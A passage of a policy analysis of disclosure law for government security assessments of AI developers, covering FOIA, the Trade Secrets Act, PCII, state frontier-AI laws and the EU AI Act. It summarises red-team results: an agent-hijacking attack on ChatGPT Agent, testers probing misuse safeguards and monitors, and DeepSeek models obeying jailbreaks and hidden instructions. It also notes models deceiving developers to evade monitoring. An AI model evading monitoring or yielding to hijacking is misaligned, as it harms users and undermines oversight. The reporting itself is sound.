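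An agency could learn more by recording what developers refuse to show. If a developer withheld its penetration test results, the assessor could write down the reason, offer to receive them through the PCII program, and see whether the developer changed its answer. There are too few developers to produce good statistics, but the records would show which documents developers share only with legal protection and which they would share or withhold regardless.

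## What may the agency or the company still tell the public?

An assessment can become public without a FOIA request if the agency announces its findings or the developer posts them on its blog. The law restricts the agency much more than the developer, so what the public learns depends largely on what the developer chooses to share.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that dates to the nineteenth century, limits what officials may publish from a company's submissions. NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* quotes the main clause, which forbids federal officers and employees to disclose certain business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, the Act covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets. Officials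 who break it face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and they lose their jobs.

An assessor's file contains a lot of information about a developer's operations, and the Trade Secrets Act covers what officials learn through "any examination or investigation", whether or not the company handed it over. Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person. If an assessor notices an unlocked door, Exemption 4 may not let the agency withhold that discovery from someone who requests it, but the Trade Secrets Act might still stop the agency from announcing it.

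Both rules can apply because FOIA requires agencies to release records that no exemption covers, and that requirement counts as legal authorization. An agency may therefore have to give a requester a finding that it could not safely have volunteered. Officials who want the public to know about the door might welcome a request.

Prosecutors don't seem to use the Act much. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. The Act's text, as given in the Department of Commerce's *Trade Secrets Act 18 USC 1905*, names federal officers and employees, and people whom private organizations have assigned to an agency under a federal exchange program. It doesn't mention an ordinary contractor's staff, so an agency that hires a contractor to assess a developer also needs a nondisclosure agreement.

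### Chrysler v. Brown

The main case on the Trade Secrets Act began when Chrysler, the car manufacturer, tried to stop a Defense Department agency from releasing reports about Chrysler's workforce. The company had to file the reports because it held government contracts. It argued that both FOIA and the Act prohibited their release.

The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a company can't use FOIA to block a release, because the law's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. According to Chan Robles's summary of the decision, FOIA protects a submitter's interest in confidentiality "only to the extent that this interest is endorsed by the agency".

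Chrysler had more success with its argument under the Trade Secrets Act. The government said that Labor Department regulations had authorized the release, but the Court disagreed, according to the opinion on FindLaw. For a regulation to authorize disclosure, Congress must have given the agency power to make it, and the agency must have followed the proper procedure, as LexPlug's *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown Case Brief* explains. An agency therefore can't use an internal memo to authorize publishing a developer's secrets.

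The Court did not let companies sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but they can ask a judge to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside unlawful agency actions. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges confirmed that courts review the decision based on the agency's record, according to Counsel Stack's *Chrysler Corp. v. Schlesinger* (1979). A developer that objects to a release may not be able to add evidence in court, so it should give the agency its evidence before the agency decides.

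*Chrysler* left important questions open, as the Department of Justice's *Business Confidentiality After Chrysler* (1980) acknowledged. One was how much the Trade Secrets Act overlaps with Exemption 4. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covers at least as much as the exemption does. If a developer's penetration test qualifies under Exemption 4, federal officials therefore usually can't choose to release it. That gives the developer much more assurance than the exemption alone, but the ruling came long before *Argus Leader* broadened the meaning of "confidential", and a court might hesitate to broaden a criminal statute in the same way.

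Agencies could also argue that the Act prohibits the disclosure of everything Exemption 4 covers, and that they therefore do not have to show that a release would cause harm. Judges have good reason to resist this argument, because accepting it would leave the harm requirement with very little effect on business records.

A company can sue to block a release only if it learns about the release beforehand, and no judge can make a published diagram secret again. President Reagan's order requires an agency to notify the company when somebody requests the company's records, but it doesn't cover a press release that the agency writes on its own. A developer that wants a chance to object should ask for advance notice in its agreement with the assessor.

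### Public warnings

Officials can't release PCII, but the same statute allows them to use it to issue "advisories, alerts, and warnings" about potential threats to critical infrastructure. They can address these to particular companies, a whole sector, other governments or the general public. They must take appropriate steps to protect the source of the submission and any information that is proprietary, commercially sensitive or specific to the submitter.

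The clause works well for warning the public about dangers that many companies share, but badly for a problem at one company. If the developer's penetration test showed that a flaw in popular remote-access software let the testers reach the model weights, CISA could warn everyone who uses the software without mentioning the developer. It could not easily announce that this developer's weights are unsafe, because that information is specific to the submitter.

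The 2015 Act has no equally clear clause on warnings, and it requires agencies to withhold indicators from the public. A cautious official would probably give the technical details to defenders and publish only a general description.

If the agency relies on a PCII submission, it can describe the flaw as long as it hides the developer's identity. The 2015 Act doesn't cover names or verdicts, so under that law the agency can name the developer and state a verdict, but it must leave out the flaw.

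### Classification and confidentiality agreements

An agency can't publish classified findings until it declassifies them, but it can plan for that from the start. Obama's order requires officials to set a date or event that ends the classification. If they can't choose an earlier date, classification normally lasts ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. For the agency's report (d), it could end when the developer repairs the flaws.

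An assessor could also write a short unclassified statement alongside a secret report. The order forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, so they couldn't classify one developer's good result to help another. In exceptional cases, a senior official can release information that still qualifies for classification if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for secrecy.

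A confidentiality agreement can restrict an agency even when no statute does. If the agency promises not to publish its verdict (e) without the developer's consent, it must still release the verdict when someone requests it under FOIA and no exemption applies. But the promise can stop the agency from volunteering the verdict, so it may stay private if nobody requests it.

Executive Order 14409 requires suitable nondisclosure terms for the government's access to models but doesn't specify whether developers can veto publication. A spokesperson said that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether CAISI needs the companies' permission to publish what it finds.

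### What the developer can publish

None of these statutes stops a developer from publishing its own records. The Trade Secrets Act binds federal officials, and the PCII statute and the 2015 Act limit what governments do with a submission. The developer in the invented file could send CISA its network diagram, penetration test and intrusion log and also post all three online. That would be foolish, because thieves could read them and Exemption 4 would no longer cover whatever it had posted.

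A contract may limit what the developer can tell the public. For example, a cloud provider might forbid its customers from describing its network, or an assessor might require the developer to keep the testing methods secret.

Classification can restrict the developer too. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) allows agencies to share their classified assessments of a model with its developer "as appropriate". Employees with security clearances who read such an assessment could not publish it, even if it was favorable. The developer could probably still publish the results of tests it ran itself, since the government neither produced nor controlled them.

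Within those limits, the developer chooses what to make public. It can publish a favorable assessment and withhold an unfavorable one, quote only the most flattering sentence in a long report, or announce that the government tested its model but leave out the result. Anyone who wants the rest has to file a FOIA request, and the agency can reply that the developer made only the quoted sentence public.

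### The testing of OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, most of the public information about a round of government testing came from the companies being tested. CAISI (2025) published a three-paragraph note about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic and referred readers to the companies' blogs for details. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had worked with CAISI, did much the same in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

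OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave a fairly candid account of how CAISI had found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought an attacker could not exploit either flaw. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

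The post also covered UK AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse of OpenAI's models. The testers had versions of the models without certain guardrails, and could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor for misuse. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI made a range of changes. OpenAI relayed UK AISI's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but did not publish the reports. It also implied that skilled testers could still get past the safeguards when testing ended, though with much more effort.

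Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) said that the two institutes had access to the company's systems at several stages of development. As with OpenAI, readers had to rely on the company to choose which parts of that work to report.

OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting that the attack on its agent often worked. But it wrote about the two flaws only after fixing them, so it could report a good outcome. A developer that hasn't fixed a flaw has good reason to stay silent, partly for everyone's safety. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer passed its assessment, failed it or never had one.

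### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI publishes much more about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It was also about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hidden instructions meant to hijack it.

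The following spring, CAISI (2026) checked DeepSeek's claims about its V4 Pro model. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and some of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

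Outsiders had no such check on what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their joint testing. CAISI publishes some results for American models, but mostly as comparisons. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent, and V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 percent.

In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models, which the text doesn't name, completed 28.5. The evaluation also found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to attack computers. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public didn't learn from the evaluation how well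 those safeguards worked.

This difference has reasonable explanations. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it rented or controlled and didn't need DeepSeek's help, so it had little reason to promise the company secrecy. American developers, by contrast, hand over models before release and often weaken the safeguards for the testers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on models that were still unreleased. Publishing everything could expose the developers' plans and help people misuse their models.

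CAISI could probably publish more without losing the developers' cooperation. In late 2024, its predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model before release, and UK AISI lists the published evaluations on its website. Both companies were still working with CAISI in 2026. UK AISI has since published its own results for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

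Those examples give less reason to expect that the public will see results about company security. A report that a model is very good at hacking may alarm people, but it also advertises the model's ability, while a developer gets no such benefit from a report that thieves could steal the model's weights.

### Tests of models and tests of companies

All these publications concern models or products. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent threatened its users but would not have given an attacker OpenAI's weights. CAISI does not appear to have published any assessment of how well a developer protects its weights. A developer can truthfully announce that the government tested its model, and some readers will assume the government also approved the company's security.

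Claims about classified tests are even harder for outsiders to assess. If a developer announced that its model was not dangerous enough to count as a covered frontier model, outsiders would know neither the model's score nor the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. These centers might well catch mistakes, but the public would still have to trust them without seeing their evidence.

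### Laws against misleading statements

A developer can't lie about a result without legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something important, and investors can sue over false statements connected with the purchase or sale of securities. A developer could face both kinds of action if it announced that the government had found its weights safe when the agency had concluded that they were not safe from a state attacker.

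A half-truth can be illegal too. Suppose the developer told investors that government testers had praised its defenses, but left out that the same testers had gained access to the weights. That statement could be misleading even if the praise was real. Saying nothing is usually safer for the developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a central rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure silence. Vague boasts such as "industry-leading security" are also hard to challenge, because courts often treat them as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

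The harder problem is proving that the developer misled people. An investor who suspects this needs the unfavorable finding, which may appear only in a report that the agency can't release. The limits on PCII can keep the developer's own submission from both investors and the Federal Trade Commission, and the government can object if the evidence is classified. The Commission can investigate with its own powers, but it has to suspect something first. Prosecutors could use the submission, but they would have to prove fraud beyond a reasonable doubt.

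The agency may see that a developer's announcement is misleading but have no right to say so. Its agreement with the developer could allow it to publish its verdict whenever the developer describes the result in public. An honest developer would lose very little by accepting that term. The agency would still have to leave out technical details and could not publish a classified verdict, but it could correct a false impression, much as CAISI did with DeepSeek's scores.

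### What the agency can do with the six items

The table applies if the three flaws haven't been fixed and the developer used the right channel for each law. It combines Exemption 4 with the Trade Secrets Act because the exemption alone lets an agency withhold information but doesn't require it to. "May publish" means that the law in that column doesn't prohibit publication, although another law or a confidentiality agreement still might.

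| Item | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | PCII | 2015 Act | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Network diagram | Must withhold | Must withhold | Must withhold parts that show a weakness or defense; may publish the rest | Must withhold if classified, though government control is open to dispute |
| (b) Penetration test | Must withhold if the findings count as commercial | Must withhold | Must withhold the flaws and how to exploit them; may publish the rest | Must withhold if classified, though government control is open to dispute |
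| (c) Intrusion log | Probably must withhold internal details; may be able to publish addresses and dates | Must withhold | Must withhold details of the attack; may publish ordinary entries | Must withhold if classified, though government control is open to dispute |
| (d) Agency's report | Must withhold passages that reveal the developer's secrets; unclear for the assessors' own discoveries | Must withhold passages from the submission and anything that identifies the submitter; may publish the rest | Must withhold indicators that the developer shared; may publish the rest | Must withhold classified passages; may publish the rest |
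| (e) One-line verdict | Probably may publish | May publish if it does not identify the submitter | May publish | Must withhold if classified |
| (f) Fact of the assessment | Disputed; may withhold if it counts as the developer's commercial information | Must withhold if it identifies the submitter | May publish | May publish unless the fact itself is classified |

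## How do laws that compel reporting divide the secret from the public?

Without a law compelling disclosure, an AI developer mostly decides what the public learns about its security. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that remove part of that choice by requiring the largest developers to report certain risks and incidents to officials and to publish an account of how they manage those risks. A 2022 US federal law will require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. All five laws keep secret most of what officials receive.

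Secrecy has a different purpose when reporting is mandatory than when it is voluntary. In *Critical Mass*, the D.C. Circuit worried that volunteers would stop cooperating, but a company with a legal duty to report can't simply stop. California's constitution requires the legislature to explain why it limits access to public records. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explains that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and doesn't mention trade secrets or candor.

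Laws that compel reporting still depend on companies' candor, because it is easier to force a company to file a report than to make it disclose much in one. SB 53 requires little more than the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

### What the states keep secret

All three state laws place their main duties on large frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, the danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,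 by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, exempts three kinds of report from California's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, companies' assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and reports from employees who raise concerns. Officials can pass the incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. A state exemption doesn't bind federal agencies, so one that received a copy would need a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

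In California, stealing model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copied a developer's weights and secretly used them without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would probably have no incident to report, and it would keep the intrusion log in the invented file (c) to itself. New York and Illinois use the same definition but give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

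The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, and reports stay exempt when the state passes them to another public body. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the Assembly's text of the amendment, the exemption for internal-use assessments cites the wrong section, the one on what companies must publish. A requester could argue that the assessments are therefore not exempt, but a judge would probably read the exemption as covering them, since it would otherwise have almost no purpose.

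### What developers must publish

All three state laws require a large developer to post a framework on its website describing how it manages catastrophic risk. One required topic is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". This is the only part of the framework that must address what a security assessment covers, and the laws don't specify how much the developer must reveal. California's law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York therefore has a stronger argument against a developer whose framework is vague.

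Neither wording obviously requires a developer to say what kind of attacker its defenses can stop. A developer could probably comply by writing that it encrypts its weights, limits employees' access and watches for intruders. That would be useful, but a company at almost any level of RAND's scale could write the same thing.

According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor would have sent a summary to the state's attorney general, exempt from the public records law. The final version has no audit, but the public could not have used that law to obtain the summary anyway.

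Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. If those evaluators included government testers, the report might be the first public sign of their involvement.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. Unlike securities law, this rule applies whether or not anyone bought shares. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

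State officials will publish very little themselves. They must send the governor and legislators an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reports must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to choose between reporting only the number of incidents and describing them in a way that identifies the developer.

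The annual reports could add more to what the public knows about models that deceive their developers than about incidents that kill people, which the news will often cover. A model that uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and outsiders might never hear of it without the reports.

### Who can check a redaction?

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois copied this rule.

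The description resembles a Vaughn index, but a FOIA requester can ask a judge to compare the index with the records. Someone who doubts a developer's redaction has no similar right, because the developer's own files aren't public records and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. California's law doesn't require the developer to give the attorney general the unredacted version, so the attorney general would have to suspect a bad redaction and then demand the retained copy, presumably as part of an investigation.

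New York's original law required developers to make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and its attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required a yearly independent audit, with a published summary. Neither requirement is in the amended text. The new office that administers the law, part of the Department of Financial Services, may write rules that require more reporting or publication, so it could restore some of what was removed.

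### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois kept the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement one of the law's most distinctive features.

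Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. To protect its secrets, the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

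The auditor then writes a report that must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials receive only the redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, what they see is also redacted.

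The Act also exempts any unredacted report that officials possess from the state's records law, along with auditors' notes and working papers. Its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of these documents another way, perhaps during an investigation.

An auditor could check more redactions than any member of the public. The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act, including its redaction rule, so an auditor who compared the published framework with the full one could report that the developer had hidden something without good reason. The auditor can't check redactions in the audit report itself, because the developer makes them after receiving the report. The next year's auditor could, though by then the information might be out of date.

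The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer in the invented file announced that government testers had found its weights safe, when the agency had concluded the opposite, an auditor who saw the agency's report might have to call the announcement a material deviation. The California and New York laws don't assign an independent person to make that comparison.

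A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own security framework, not whether that framework is adequate. If the framework promises only to stop ordinary criminals, an auditor could correctly find that the developer kept its promise even though a foreign state could quickly steal the model's weights. A developer that promised to stop state attackers and fell short would get a worse report. This gives developers a reason to promise less, which is a weakness in a law that lets each company write its own standard.

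Developers may eventually be able to comply with a federal standard instead of Illinois's own rules. The state can designate a federal standard as a substitute if it requires substantially equivalent audits. The Act doesn't expressly require the standard to make audit results public, so a developer could argue for a substitute that kept them secret. Officials could reply that publication is one of the audit requirements the standard has to match.

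Wilson Sonsini reported in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more open to challenge because of the audit.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also combines secrecy and publication, but it gives officials far more to read. *Article 78* requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, expressly including trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Because it covers "any other natural or legal person involved", it should apply to a contractor hired to assess a developer. The American Trade Secrets Act doesn't clearly cover such contractors. *Recital 167* describes the duty as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities, and lists public and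 national security among the interests it protects.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the details about security. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's mandatory duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer of the most capable models sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defenses are meant to stop. It then sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report describes the goal, the defenses and how they meet it. Developers must submit the reports without redactions unless national security law requires them.

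The code also treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, as a reportable incident even if nobody has been injured. On this point it goes much further than the American state laws.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The model report summaries describe security measures at a high level, and developers can remove details that would weaken those measures or expose sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare a summary with the full report, so its officials can tell whether a developer removed too much, though Article 78 would limit what they could tell anyone else.

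Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, whether or not the developer signed the code. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In the invented file, the developer chose to give its penetration test (b) to an American agency. If the Commission needed the test to judge whether the developer protected its model adequately, the developer would find it harder to refuse.

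Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized Article 78 for favoring secrecy over scrutiny and proposed giving regulators access on "confidential but enforceable terms". The code and the Commission's new powers partly provide this for the most capable models, but the public would still have to trust the regulators. A member of the public could try requesting documents under the EU's access-to-documents law, which, unlike FOIA, lets people argue that an overriding public interest outweighs a company's commercial interests. But people can't use that argument when officials withhold a document for reasons of public security, which officials would be most likely to cite for a report on weak defenses.

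### Federal incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to report a serious cyberattack to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize it, and then set a new target of May 2026.

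The proposal would cover most companies above small-business size in critical infrastructure sectors. Information technology is one of those sectors, so a leading AI developer could be covered. Companies would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the theft of a model's weights would probably qualify even if no one was injured.

Because the PCII program covers only voluntary submissions, Congress wrote separate protections for these compelled reports. The reports are exempt from disclosure under FOIA and state records laws. Regulators generally can't use information they obtained solely through a report to take action against the company, unless the agency accepts these reports in place of its own required ones.

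The Act also keeps the report, and anything the company created solely to prepare it, out of evidence and pretrial discovery. Unlike the PCII rules, this protection doesn't cover documents that already existed, so a hospital suing the developer could still ask for the intrusion log.

A company that doesn't report gets less protection. CISA can ask it for information and issue a subpoena if it doesn't answer adequately. If the response suggests that the company broke the law, CISA can give the response to prosecutors or regulators. A voluntary program can protect companies that share information, but it has little power over those that don't.

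In return for this secrecy, the public gets quarterly reports from CISA with anonymized, aggregated findings. These should hide individual companies' identities better than the states' annual reports do, because they will draw on thousands of companies across many industries. For the same reason, they will reveal very little about AI developers.

### What would the public learn about the verdict?

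The table compares the five laws. "Redaction" refers to what a company removes from a document it has to publish.

| Law | Who submits | What is protected | What must be published | Who can check a redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | AI developers; some duties apply only to large ones | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employee reports | Framework, transparency reports, anonymized annual summary | Attorney general, if an investigation obtains the full text |
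| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Incident reports and internal-use assessments | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same, plus an independent auditor's report | Same as California, plus unredacted audits and auditors' papers | Same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | The auditor; the attorney general, if an investigation obtains the full text |
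| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Confidential information that authorities obtain | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | AI Office |
| 2022 federal Act | Covered critical infrastructure companies | Incident and ransom reports | Anonymized quarterly findings by CISA | Not applicable; companies publish nothing |

None of these laws clearly requires anyone to publish the one-line verdict (e).

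In California and New York, whether a developer must disclose the agency's verdict depends on whether the assessment behind it belongs in the transparency report. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, and a thief could use poorly stored weights to help make a biological weapon. That weakens the argument a developer could make that the report covers risks from the model, not the building and computers the agency examined. If the agency's assessment was part of the developer's own process for managing that risk, the developer should summarize the result. A developer that kept the assessment separate from that process could probably leave the result out.

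Another gap in SB 53 is that it doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the developer had promised the agency not to publish the results, it could argue that this promise overrode California's duty to publish. The state could answer that a memorandum of understanding isn't necessarily a contract, or that the developer could describe the result without quoting the agency.

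Illinois's law gives the public its best chance of learning about a security failure. If the developer promised in its framework to protect against nation-state attackers, the auditor would have to explain a failure to do so as a material deviation. The developer could try to redact that explanation to protect its cybersecurity. But it would have trouble showing that it needed to remove the bare conclusion, and the high-level summary of the findings should mention that conclusion in some form. If the developer made no such promise, readers might see only that it had complied.

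In Europe, the AI Office could similarly conclude from the developer's model report that its security is weak, but it would have to respect Article 78 when deciding what to tell the public. The developer would describe its defenses in its published summary, but wouldn't necessarily admit that they fall short. The 2022 federal Act wouldn't apply, because a finding of weak security isn't a cyberattack.

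### Do the published summaries say too little?

Critics can fairly object that a developer could meet most of these duties while hiding what people most need to know. Its framework might list a dozen sensible precautions without revealing that they can't stop a foreign intelligence service. Readers also couldn't compare two developers, because each describes its practices in its own words, and an anonymized count of incidents wouldn't help them decide which company to trust.

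The usual objection to publishing more detail is that it would help attackers. This is a strong reason to withhold network diagrams and unpatched flaws, which the state laws sensibly let developers remove. It is a much weaker reason to withhold an auditor's verdict or the security goal that the EU's code asks developers to set. A developer could publish the class of attacker it aims to stop, and an auditor's yes or no on whether it succeeds, without describing any of its machines. Attackers could still use a "no" to choose a target, so a law might give the developer a few months to improve its defenses before the verdict is published.

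The reply about attackers also doesn't justify showing state officials only redacted documents. An official who read the full text could catch an unjustified redaction without publishing anything. An extra copy in a government office could be stolen, but Illinois already lets developers address that risk during audits by keeping the documents on their own premises, and officials could read them there too.
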